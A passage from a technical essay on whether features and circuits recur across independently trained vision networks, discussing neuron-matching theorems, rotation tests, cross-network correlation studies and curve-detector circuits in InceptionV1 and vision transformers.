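A network with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ has at least $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ used neurons in that layer. If the linear matches are exact and A's layer has $d_\ell$ neurons, therefore,

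$$\text{share of A's neurons with a partner} \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

The proof relies on the creases that ReLU creates. As the values in A's layer change steadily, the next layer changes at a constant rate until some neuron crosses zero, where the rate changes abruptly and forms a crease. A linear map that keeps distinct values distinct can't add or remove creases. Since the next layers of A and B match linearly, their creases must occur for the same inputs, so wherever a used neuron in A is zero, some neuron in B must also be zero. Under the linear match, B's neuron is a weighted sum of A's values plus a constant. Two such sums that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so B's neuron is a multiple of A's.

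The multiple can be negative. With $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$, for example,

$$\rho(x)+\rho(y)+\rho(-x-y)=\rho(-x)+\rho(-y)+\rho(x+y),$$

so three neurons can all change sign without altering their sum. A curve detector's partner could therefore be a neuron that fires when the curve detector is inhibited, which nobody would call a curve detector.

### Rotating two neurons

The earlier pair of networks also shows why the theorem works. Network A has a neuron for vertical edges, with value $x$, and a neuron for horizontal edges, with value $y$. Network B's neurons compute the difference and sum of these values. If we divide both by $\sqrt2$, B's neurons compute $(x-y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x+y)/\sqrt2$, which makes B a copy of A with its axes rotated by 45 degrees.

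| Input $(x,y)$ | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |

Before ReLU, A and B match perfectly. After ReLU, B's outputs for the first two inputs add up to (0.71, 0.71), and so do its outputs for the last two. Applying any affine map (a matrix plus an offset) to B's outputs would keep these two sums equal to each other. But A's outputs add up to (1, 0) for the first two inputs and (0, 1) for the last two, so no affine map turns B's outputs into A's. No affine map turns A's outputs into B's either, because A gives (0, 0) for both the second and the fourth input, while B gives two different outputs.

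Whether this matters depends on what the next layer has to compute. Suppose it has to compute only the sum of A's two outputs, which is 1, 0, 1, 0 for the four inputs. B's second neuron gives 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, which is the same signal on a smaller scale, so the rotated network solves this task too. Adding a fifth input, (1, −1), rules out the rotated network, because A's sum is 1 but B's second neuron gives 0. B's first neuron can't make up the difference, since the fourth input already forces its weight to be zero.

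### The bound for a layer like mixed3b

If a layer has 480 neurons, the width of mixed3b, and the task requires 120 used neurons there, the bound is 120/480, so at least a quarter of the neurons have partners. Any particular ten neurons, such as the curve detectors, might all be among the other 360. The count alone would guarantee a partner for at least one of the ten only if the task required 471 or more used neurons.

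For a neuron known to be used, however, the theorem guarantees a partner whatever the value of $m$. Neuron 379 is probably used, since it fires in 11% of cases, which puts photographs on both sides of its threshold, and the next layer almost certainly gives it some weight. If the other conditions held, a second network would need a neuron tuned to the same orientation as neuron 379. It would also need partners for the rest of the family, including the double curve neurons, and would have gaps at the same orientations. This is a much stronger prediction than saying that the second network has some curve detectors.

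The figure of 120 is invented, because nobody knows $m$ for mixed3b. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating it by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones. If a narrower network still performs well, $m$ is no larger than the number of neurons it uses. But the bound requires a minimum value for $m$, and a failed attempt to narrow the layer doesn't establish one, because training may have missed a solution. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m$ to be a sizable fraction of the width in many real networks, partly because larger networks keep performing better. That suggests extra neurons are useful somewhere, but it doesn't show how many mixed3b requires.

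### From the last layer back to the first

The matching theorem doesn't explain why two networks would match linearly. Yamins and Nayebi's zippering theorem assumes a linear match at only one late layer and derives neuron matches in the layers before it.

Each neuron in the late layer is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer before. If the late layers of the two networks match linearly, both networks express the same function as such a sum. The creases of the two sums must coincide, which pairs up the neurons one layer earlier. In this theorem, each neuron is a positive multiple of its partner. The earlier layers therefore also match linearly, and the argument repeats layer by layer towards the input.

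This result requires more conditions. Each layer must be minimal, meaning roughly that every neuron makes a visible contribution and none duplicates or cancels another's. ReLU sets a neuron's negative values to zero, which can hide some of its creases, so the creases that remain visible must be enough to identify the whole neuron. All the creases of one neuron in A must also belong to a single neuron in B, a requirement that Yamins and Nayebi themselves call "clobberingly strong".

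Yamins and Nayebi show that, under certain assumptions, the last two conditions fail only for combinations of weights that a random choice would hit with probability zero. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro found them one such combination after several hours of searching. In this example, two small networks compute the same function with different middle layers, using softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth relative of ReLU. It needs one weight of exactly −1 and two of exactly 0. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could in principle favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

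The theorem takes its name from an experiment whose results, plotted layer by layer, look like the teeth of a zip. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained several copies of a network based on AlexNet, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. They used linear maps to predict one copy's responses to 10,000 photographs from another's. The copies were close to a linear match at every layer before the nonlinear step. The match was only moderate after that step, especially in the intermediate layers, but it became close again after the next layer's weighted sums.

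This supports the assumption of near-linear matches, though for networks somewhat different from the classifiers in the Circuits thread. Thobani and colleagues used softplus with added noise instead of ReLU, and compared only the units at the centre of the image. They trained the networks by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell whether two altered pictures came from the same original, although Yamins and Nayebi describe the networks as trained to categorize ImageNet. Of the mappings they tried, matching individual neurons gave the least accurate predictions, which fits the theorems less well.

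### How real classifiers fit the conditions

Two copies of AlexNet fit the theory most closely, because they share an architecture that is a plain stack of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps. A convolution is a weighted sum with shared weights, so the proof of the matching theorem still applies if each position of a channel counts as a separate unit. Counted this way, mixed3b has $480\times28\times28=376{,}320$ units. Max pooling adds its own creases where the largest value moves from one position to another, so Yamins and Nayebi recommend comparing networks just before or just after pooling. It is unknown whether AlexNet's layers are minimal.

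InceptionV1's first layer gives a specific reason to doubt minimality, because it contains pairs of Gabor filters with opposite signs. An exact pair, $z$ and $-z$, has only one crease, at $z=0$, so the theory doesn't count them as two separate neurons, although the next layer needs both to compute $|z|$. Real pairs are never exact opposites, so they strictly meet the condition, but near-duplicates weaken any approximate version of the theorems.

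Comparing InceptionV1 with AlexNet is harder because InceptionV1 is much deeper. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the matching theorem in which neurons in one layer can match neurons in any of several neighbouring layers of a deeper network. This would suit InceptionV1, which has curve-sensitive neurons in four successive layers. But this version assumes that each neuron in the shallower network matches a single neuron in the deeper one, not a group working together. Yamins and Nayebi consider this assumption doubtful for designs with tied parallel branches or hard bottlenecks, which they say need case-by-case analysis. InceptionV1's modules have parallel branches, and its curve circuit passes through a bottleneck from 256 channels to 32.

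The last layers of the two classifiers can't match exactly either. If they did, a linear map could recover InceptionV1's answers from AlexNet's output, even though AlexNet is considerably less accurate.

Residual networks raise another problem, because their blocks add to a running sum. Yamins and Nayebi show that if every block reads the running sum only through weighted sums, one can rotate its axes and undo the rotation in the weights without changing the network's outputs. Individual channels of the running sum then need not match across networks, though neurons inside the blocks still can. In ResNetV2-50, however, each block begins by rescaling the channels of the running sum and applying ReLU to each one, so a rotation would change the result. Its channels may therefore be as constrained as those of a plain network. But the published proof for residual blocks covers branches with one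 ReLU step, and most of ResNetV2-50's computation happens in branches with three.

The theorems compare two solutions to the same task, but universality is about networks trained on different tasks. The theorems therefore don't predict that a network trained on Places365 will share features with one trained on ImageNet. Yamins and Nayebi treat the similarity of networks trained on different tasks as a separate hypothesis, which for now is supported mostly by observation.

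### When the match is only approximate

Real networks match only approximately, so the approximate versions of the theorems matter most in practice. Let $\omega_\ell$ be the typical error of the linear map between the two networks at layer $\ell$, and let $\|W\|$ measure the size of B's weights into the next layer. The share of neurons in A that have a partner of at least a chosen accuracy is then at least

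$$\frac{m_\ell}{d_\ell}-\frac{\left(\|W\|\,\omega_\ell+\omega_{\ell+1}\right)^2}{\kappa^2\,d_\ell},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the chosen accuracy and on the set of networks under consideration. In the example with 480 neurons and an $m$ of 120, suppose the error in brackets is five times $\kappa$. The formula then deducts 25 neurons, and the guaranteed share falls from 25% to about 20%. At eleven times $\kappa$, it deducts 121 and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi prove that $\kappa$ is above zero but haven't calculated it for any real architecture.

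An example gives reason to suspect that $\kappa$ is small for curve detectors. Suppose A has ten detectors spaced evenly around the circle, 36 degrees apart, and B's ten lie halfway between them. Before ReLU, each detector's value follows the cosine of the angle between the curve and its preferred orientation. All twenty values are therefore linear combinations of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the curve's orientation, so a linear map can convert either layer's values into the other's even though every detector is 18 degrees from its nearest counterpart.

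Suppose the next layer in each network combines its detectors into a signal meant to rise and fall twice as the curve makes a full turn, weighting each detector by the target signal's value at its preferred orientation. The best linear map from B's signal to A's then leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained. If the signal has to rise and fall four times per turn, the best map leaves over half unexplained. A task that requires only rough orientation would therefore barely constrain the detectors' preferred orientations, while one that requires finer distinctions would fix them, as the contravariance principle predicts. Which case applies to InceptionV1 depends on how finely the layers after mixed3b must distinguish curve orientations.

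The approximate zippering theorem is more fragile because errors can grow at every step back. If $e$ is the mismatch at the last layer compared, and $L_t$ limits how much the error can grow in going back from layer $t+1$ to layer $t$, then the share of neurons at layer $r$ with a partner of accuracy $\theta$ or better is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_t L_t^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}.$$

This holds for ReLU networks whose neurons are scaled to a typical value of 1, provided the error stays small enough at each step. Mixed3b is seven steps before the last of InceptionV1's twelve layers, so if the error at most doubles at each step, it can grow by a factor of up to 128. For an accuracy of 0.9 and 480 neurons, the guarantee disappears once $e$ exceeds about 0.017. The theorem may therefore guarantee nothing about the curve detectors of two classifiers, even if their last layers are very similar.

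One direct way to test the principle is to make the task harder and check whether independently trained networks become more alike. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues that did this with recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar but their weights more different. Yamins and Nayebi take this as support, because their theory constrains what the neurons compute but allows many settings of the weights to compute it.

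## Whether single neurons recur or only the space they span

Under the conditions of Yamins and Nayebi's matching theorem, if two networks match linearly at successive layers, their used neurons must also match one by one. The other two views of recurrence imply weaker matches. If curves are natural for vision, other networks should detect curves, but their neurons need not be tuned to the same orientations as InceptionV1's. If photographs and small filters fully explain the recurrence, two layers might carry the same information but divide it among their neurons in unrelated ways.

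That last possibility would weaken the case for the Circuits explanations. A "curve neuron" in InceptionV1 would reflect one of many ways to divide a shared space. In the tangent-curve account, particular early neurons excite neuron 379 at particular positions. A second network that divided the space differently would have no counterpart to neuron 379, so an explanation stated in terms of that neuron wouldn't apply to it.

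### The sum and difference of two neurons

Suppose two neurons in one network have values $a$ and $b$ that are uncorrelated and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. In a second network, one neuron computes $p=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and another computes $q=(a-b)/\sqrt2$. As with the edge detectors in the earlier example, linear regression recovers the first pair from the second without error. But the correlation between single neurons is only

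$$\operatorname{corr}(a,p)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,p)}{\sigma\cdot\sigma}=\frac{\sigma^2/\sqrt2}{\sigma^2}\approx 0.71,$$

and the other three pairings give the same figure, apart from a minus sign for $b$ and $q$. So the best single partner explains half of a neuron's variance, while the two together explain all of it. Mixing more neurons makes single partners worse. A neuron that combines four uncorrelated neurons equally has a correlation of 0.5 with each, and one that combines sixteen has a correlation of 0.25.

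There is some reason to expect neurons to be more than arbitrary mixtures, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This gives the layer what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with single neurons, though the paper notes that this isn't guaranteed. In InceptionV1, sparse autoencoders found curve features at orientations that no single neuron covers.

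### Pairing off neurons in four copies of AlexNet

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured both kinds of agreement in *Convergent Learning*, years before the Circuits thread. They trained four networks on ImageNet, using the same slightly modified AlexNet design but different random starting weights. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. For each layer, they calculated the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in another, over all validation images and all positions in them.

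They then paired the neurons in two ways. One method matches each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons share one. The other requires one-to-one pairs and maximizes the total correlation. The two methods agreed for most neurons. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much less correlated, perhaps because the networks have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the sixth has to pair with a neuron that is almost unrelated.

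Li and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so the researchers could see how many neurons each prediction needed.

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty of 0.001 |
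|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, the penalty hardly increased the error. With it, predicting a conv2 neuron took an average of only 2.5 neurons from the other network. In conv1, the average was 4.7 under a slightly heavier penalty. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of neurons span the same spaces in different networks, though the individual neurons within a group may differ. They described the code as a mixture of single neurons and small groups.

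The evidence for this conclusion comes from the first two layers. With the heaviest penalties, the error in every layer was between about 0.48 and 0.52, which is probably close to what a constant guess would score. By that standard, the maps for conv3, conv4 and conv5 predicted very little even without a penalty. The researchers couldn't fully explain this. The fitting may be part of the problem, since adding a penalty improved the conv5 predictions.

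Another possible explanation for the failure is that the later layers in the 2015 experiment spanned a common space with different neurons. The linear maps used values after ReLU, where such layers no longer match. The networks that Thobani and colleagues compared also matched less well after the nonlinear step.

A third method grouped neurons from both networks into clusters. In conv1, some clusters contained edge detectors from both networks that shared the same diagonal orientation. One conv2 cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Both networks therefore had green detectors, even though the seven neurons don't match one-to-one.

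### Rotating the axes

A correlation of 0.6 between paired neurons is hard to interpret without knowing how well arbitrary neurons would correlate. One way to find out is to rotate the axes of the space. Each neuron can be treated as an axis and each image as a point. Rotation then replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them but leaves the distances between points unchanged. Measures that compare only the space will stay the same, but agreement between single neurons should fall if the original axes matched better than arbitrary ones would.

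Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed this test for networks of unequal size. Their score is

$$s=\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\operatorname{corr}(x_i,y_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are neurons in the two networks and $P_{ij}\ge 0$ is the strength of the match between them. With $N_x$ neurons in one network and $N_y$ in the other, the matches of each $x_i$ must add up to $1/N_x$ and those of each $y_j$ to $1/N_y$. If the networks are the same size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

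The limits on $P$ prevent a large network from perfectly matching every smaller network whose neurons it contains. Suppose network X has three neurons, network Y has three unrelated ones, and network Z has all six. If each neuron were matched to its best counterpart without these limits, X and Y would both match Z perfectly despite having nothing in common. With the limits, X and Y each have a soft matching score of 0.5 with Z.

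Khosla and Williams began by randomly rotating the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet. The Gabor filters almost disappeared, although the original and rotated sets are equivalent under rotation-invariant measures. They then gradually rotated one of two trained networks and recalculated the score. For an exact copy of the two-neuron network above, the score would fall from 1 to 0.71 as the rotation increased to 45 degrees. If the axes of the two networks were unrelated, rotation would not systematically change the score.

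In their experiments, the score was highest for the original neurons and fell steadily as they rotated the axes, in both early and late layers. They found this when comparing two copies of ResNet20, a small residual network, trained from different starting weights on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They also found it when comparing ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams called the axes similar "though obviously not identical", and mentioned curve detectors as an earlier anecdotal example of this similarity.

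The test rules out the idea that neurons divide the shared space arbitrarily. But the test is weak, since two networks pass if their neurons match somewhat better than random mixtures do.

### The dispute over a shared basis

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) were more sceptical in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They used much the same score as the one-to-one version above, averaged over all layers, but asked how close it comes to perfect agreement. Two infinitely wide networks would match exactly, because their random starting weights would cover every possibility. If real networks approached this limit, widening them should raise the score. They made ResNet20 up to 32 times wider, and the score hardly changed. Pairs of networks with random weights scored higher than pairs of trained networks at every width except the narrowest.

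The comparison with random networks weakens the case for treating a high score as evidence of shared features. Neurons in an untrained network may mostly follow simple properties such as overall brightness, which would make them easy to pair. Training could then replace these simple responses with more specific features that differ from one network to the next. In that case, trained networks could have more interesting similarities despite a lower score, and the average correlation would be a poor guide to whether both have curve detectors.

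Brown and colleagues found that the choice of neurons matters. They took a small convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated one layer's values before the nonlinear step, froze the result and retrained the later layers. They repeated this layer by layer. The later layers could not compensate for the rotations, and the network did about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained. So a random way of dividing the space works poorly, even though many other ways work well.

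This fits with Khosla and Williams's results better than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because one paper compared the original neurons with random mixtures of neurons and the other compared them with a perfect match. Neurons in separately trained networks can agree much better than random mixtures do and still fall far short of a perfect match.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the rotation test to brains. They found consistent axes between individuals, between convolutional networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, added an upper limit by searching for the rotation that gives the best agreement,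 and compared it with the original axes. Separately trained language models had an average score of 0.27 with their original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, while the best rotation scored much higher than either. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional vision networks, citing the 2026 journal version of the study by Khosla and colleagues.

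For vision networks, then, rotating the axes can't improve the agreement by much. The agreement may still be low, because even the best rotation may leave a large mismatch. The method also counts strong negative correlations as matches and can match several neurons to the same counterpart.

Researchers who study how networks learn have not settled this question. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) describes a debate over whether individual neurons or dimensions of the whole population are the better units.

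### Shared weights and different predictions

Some research finds a common structure in the weights themselves. For *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,200 models. For each layer of an architecture, they looked for a few directions, or patterns of weights, from which they could approximately rebuild that layer's weights in every model with that architecture. Nine ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, had an average accuracy of 81.00%, which fell to 77.91% when the researchers rebuilt them from shared directions without further training.

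They also analysed about 500 vision transformers, leaving out the first and last layers. Sixteen directions per layer were enough to rebuild five further transformers with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals. The nine ResNets are a much smaller sample but better evidence of convergence, because they did not start from the same pretrained weights. Models that do can share directions for that reason alone.

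But a shared set of directions is weak evidence that single neurons recur. Before ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs. If one network has two neurons with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, and another has two with weights $(w_a+w_b)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_a-w_b)/\sqrt2$, all four weight vectors lie in one plane. The networks then share a weight subspace perfectly, but no neuron in one correlates with a neuron in the other at more than 0.71. Kaushik and colleagues also compare only models with the same architecture, so their results can't show that InceptionV1 and AlexNet have anything in common.

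Two networks with similar spaces may still use them differently. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested an earlier suggestion that classifiers all end up alike when trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to cause mistakes. On ImageNet, the penultimate layers became more similar by four measures as robustness increased, but the networks' classifications matched less often. On two other datasets, the layers did not consistently become more similar.

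Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, the networks' predictions agreed more. All four of their measures ignore rotation, so the similarity they found is between the spaces the neurons span, not between individual neurons. The experiment did not test early layers, but a similar problem could arise there. Two networks might both represent curves in their middle layers but pass quite different combinations of them to the next layer.

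### Fur detectors and dog detectors

Two highly correlated neurons might still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a dog detector.

An invented example shows how misleading the figure can be. Say that 10% of the photographs show dogs, all of them furry, and another 2% show fur without a dog. A fur detector that outputs 1 for fur and 0 otherwise fires on 12% of the photographs, while a similar dog detector fires on 10%. Their correlation is

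$$\frac{0.10-0.12\times0.10}{\sqrt{0.12\times0.88\times0.10\times0.90}}\approx0.90.$$

This is well above the 2015 experiment's threshold of 0.5, yet the detectors disagree about every photograph of a cat or a bear. More photographs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the confusion.

To distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector, a researcher needs pictures with only one of the two properties, such as a patch of fur on its own or a smooth statue of a dog. Early features need similar tests. A clock detector in another network might correlate with neuron 379, a curve detector that often fires strongly at clocks. Drawings of plain curves would distinguish the two. A high-low frequency detector and an object boundary detector both respond where a sharp object meets a blurred background. To tell them apart, a researcher could show both neurons an object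 boundary with equally fine texture on each side, then a change from fine to coarse texture with no object.

Such tests require someone to guess which properties to separate, but image inversion, which Klabunde and colleagues also used, does not. It alters a picture from the wrong class, say a fish, until one network represents it almost exactly as it represents a chosen dog photograph. If that network relies on fur but not ears, the altered picture gains fur but need not gain ears. A second network that relies on ears will then represent the altered picture quite differently from the dog. Robust networks agreed more on these altered pictures than ordinary networks did, which is better evidence of shared features than their agreement on photographs. The researchers applied the method to the penultimate layer, but it could also be used on a layer like mixed3b.

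Scores for whole layers can also be dominated by simple features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and more consistently than complex ones. If colour and brightness accounted for 90% of a layer's variance, a linear map could explain 90% of the variance without capturing any curve features.

### What recurs in the early layers

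The evidence that single neurons recur is strongest in the first layer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 83% of conv1 neurons had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and the best pairs were nearly identical. The networks shared a design and training images, so networks with different designs would probably match less well. Even these similar networks used their filters differently. The most active edge detector was horizontal in two of the four networks and vertical in the other two.

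Later layers may not need these particular filters. In the retraining experiment by Brown and colleagues, random rotation harmed the first few layers less than later ones. A network can apparently work fairly well without neat Gabor filters as its first-layer axes. The filters may therefore recur more because of photographs and the training process than because later layers need them.

Some of the mismatch between two networks' later layers may come from small differences near the input. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks made the neurons of the two networks match significantly better, in both a convolutional design and vision transformers.

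High-low frequency detectors and curve detectors form after the first layer, and the evidence for these later layers is more mixed. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second layer. In the corresponding layer of the 2015 networks, 63% of neurons had a counterpart above 0.5, but that figure doesn't show whether high-low frequency detectors were among them.

For curve detectors, a threshold of 0.5 is too low to settle the matter. Take the earlier example of two networks with ten curve detectors each, where every detector is 18 degrees from its nearest counterpart. If each neuron's response to a curve is instead an equal mixture of $\cos\theta$, $\cos2\theta$ and $\cos3\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from its preferred orientation, then over drawings of all orientations the correlation between nearest neighbours is

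$$\frac{\cos18^\circ+\cos36^\circ+\cos54^\circ}{3}\approx0.78.$$

Every curve detector would easily count as matched, even though the orientations in the two sets are offset as much as possible. Using drawings to measure each neuron's preferred orientation would reveal the offset. If separately trained networks had the same orientations, with the same gaps, that would be strong evidence that the individual neurons recur. If the orientations varied from network to network, the networks would share the ability to represent curves, but the particular ten neurons in InceptionV1 would be partly an accident of its training.

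## Whether the wiring recurs as well as the features

Olah and colleagues count a circuit as recurring only if the same pattern of weights connects matching features over several layers in several models. Nobody appears to have met this standard for curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors. The closest attempts cover only the weights feeding directly into high-low frequency detectors in three other convolutional networks, and a chain of features leading to curves in three vision transformers.

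### High and low frequencies in three other networks

In InceptionV1, the high-low frequency detectors take input from one group of neurons for fine texture and another for coarse texture. The weights from each group have opposite signs on the two sides of the filter. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies these groups with a factorization, which it repeats on three other networks.

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Earlier layer |
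|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | conv1_1 |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Conv2d_3b |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | B2_U1_conv1 |

In each network, one factor's synthetic image showed a fine pattern and the other's showed a coarse one. The spatial maps were again "very close to symmetric", so one factor excites the detector where the other inhibits it. This is the most direct evidence that wiring recurs, because it concerns the weights themselves.

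The article gives no figure for the symmetry. One possible measure is

$$m=-\frac{S^{\mathrm{HF}}\cdot S^{\mathrm{LF}}}{\lVert S^{\mathrm{HF}}\rVert\,\lVert S^{\mathrm{LF}}\rVert},$$

where the two maps $S$ are written as lists of numbers. It equals 1 for exact mirror images and averages 0 for unrelated maps. Two random 3×3 maps would score above 0.6 only about 3% of the time, so even a moderate score across a whole family of detectors would be informative.

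The researchers also don't report how much of the weights the two strongest factors account for. That would be more useful to know than the number of factors, which they chose in advance. In InceptionV1, they showed that each factor responds to frequency and changes little with rotation. They report no such test for the other networks, where they named the factors by how the synthetic images look.

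Whether AlexNet and InceptionV1 use the same circuit to detect high-low frequency boundaries also depends on what counts as the same circuit. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in the second layer and take their input directly from first-layer filters. InceptionV1 has two layers between its first-layer filters and its detectors, so the circuits can't match layer by layer, though they may share their last step.

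The last step may differ as well. AlexNet's first layer consists largely of colour detectors and Gabor filters, each of which has a preferred orientation. A high-frequency factor made of Gabor filters can respond equally to all orientations only by adding up filters that prefer different ones. Suppose four filters for fine stripes prefer orientations $\theta_k$ of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and each responds to stripes at angle $\theta$ with $\max(0,\cos 2(\theta-\theta_k))$. Each filter's response is zero at 45 degrees or more from its preferred orientation, but the sum of the four stays between 1 and 1.41 at every angle. AlexNet could therefore have an almost unoriented factor without any unoriented neurons. Whether this counts as the same circuit as InceptionV1's depends on whether one compares individual neurons or groups of neurons.

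### From colour contrast to curves in a transformer

For curves, the main evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each image patch, called the residual stream. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on this stream and used the resulting features as the nodes of their circuits.

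To find the connections, they estimated how much a feature $u$ in one layer affects a chosen target $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 2 above its median, $d$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and $m$ rises by 3 for each unit of $d$, the connection scores 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The researchers start from the target, keep the features in the layer below with the highest total scores, and repeat this back to the first layer. The target can be the score for a class such as "Granny Smith" or the activation of a single feature.

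The researchers chose a feature in layer 3 (counting from 0) that responds to the upper half of a curve. In the transformer trained on labels, colour-contrast features in layer 0 combine into a line detector in layer 1, and line detectors combine into a curve detector in layer 2. Curve and line detectors then combine into the more complex curve detector in layer 3. They call this circuit "mechanistically similar" to those in InceptionV1. In an appendix, they trace one curve feature in DINOv2 and one in CLIP, where lines at different angles also combine into curves.

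The sample is only one curve feature from each of three networks. But one network learned from labels, one from pictures alone and one from captions, so the order in which these features build on one another doesn't seem to depend on a particular training task.

The researchers tested the method on circuits for image classes, using 1,500 photographs. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the chosen features recovered 94.1% of the class score in the transformer trained on labels, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The advantage over random circuits was smaller for the connections. Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The researchers report no such figures for the curve circuits.

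### What the transformer circuit leaves out

According to the Circuits authors, a curve detector in InceptionV1 adds up early curves at particular positions along a longer curve. The transformer study can't test this, because it adds up the importance over all pairs of patches:

$$I(u\to d)=\sum_i\sum_j I(u_i\to d_j).$$

Here $i$ is the patch where the earlier feature is active, and $j$ is the patch where the later one is active. The sum shows that lines contribute to a curve, but it doesn't show where the lines have to be.

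Doing the same to InceptionV1 would erase most of the explanation. In the invented arch detector described earlier, a 5×5 block of weights has five 1s in the shape of an arch and 0s elsewhere. The block sums to 5, but so does every other arrangement of five 1s in the grid, and there are 53,130 arrangements in total. The transformer and InceptionV1 match in the order of their features, which is the order most people would guess, but nobody has compared the spatial arrangement of their weights.

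The sum also mixes influence that can stay within one patch ($i=j$) with influence that attention must have carried from one patch to another ($i\ne j$). InceptionV1 instead applies the same small block of weights at every position. The researchers acknowledge that their gradients capture the role of attention only indirectly.

The transformer may hardly need attention to detect small curves. When the researchers measured how curve features respond to different angles, they drew each test curve inside a single patch. Each patch is only 16 pixels wide, whereas InceptionV1's curve neurons respond most strongly to curves with a 60-pixel radius. Each token starts out with information about all 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values in its patch, so the transformer could detect such a small curve without using information from other patches. InceptionV1 has to combine evidence from neighbouring positions.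 Both networks may therefore go from detecting lines to detecting curves, but through different computations.

In InceptionV1, early curve detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector. It is also unclear whether this happens in the transformer, because the account of it mentions only features that contribute to the curve. Choosing the features with the highest scores would tend to leave out inhibitory ones, whose scores are negative.

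The nodes also depend partly on the autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with different random seeds. In an autoencoder with 512 features, 91.8% of the features had a match in the second autoencoder, but in one with 32,768 features, only 54.5% did. The figures may differ for vision transformers, but a second autoencoder trained on the same transformer could lack some of the features in the published curve circuit.

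### Comparing weights directly

Even if two networks had identical wiring, their weights could look unrelated, because the neurons they connect come in a different order or divide the same space differently. Guth and Ménard dealt with this by aligning the layers first. Suppose a layer computes the values $\phi$ in one network and $\phi'$ in another, and a rotation $A$ nearly converts one into the other, so that $\phi'\approx A\phi$. A neuron in the next layer with weights $w$ computes $w\cdot\phi$. Its counterpart in the other network must compute nearly the same number from $\phi'$, which requires

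$$w'\approx Aw.$$

After this alignment, two VGG-type networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights had very similar leading patterns of channel weights. This suggests that much of the wiring recurs from one training run to the next, at least for whole layers.

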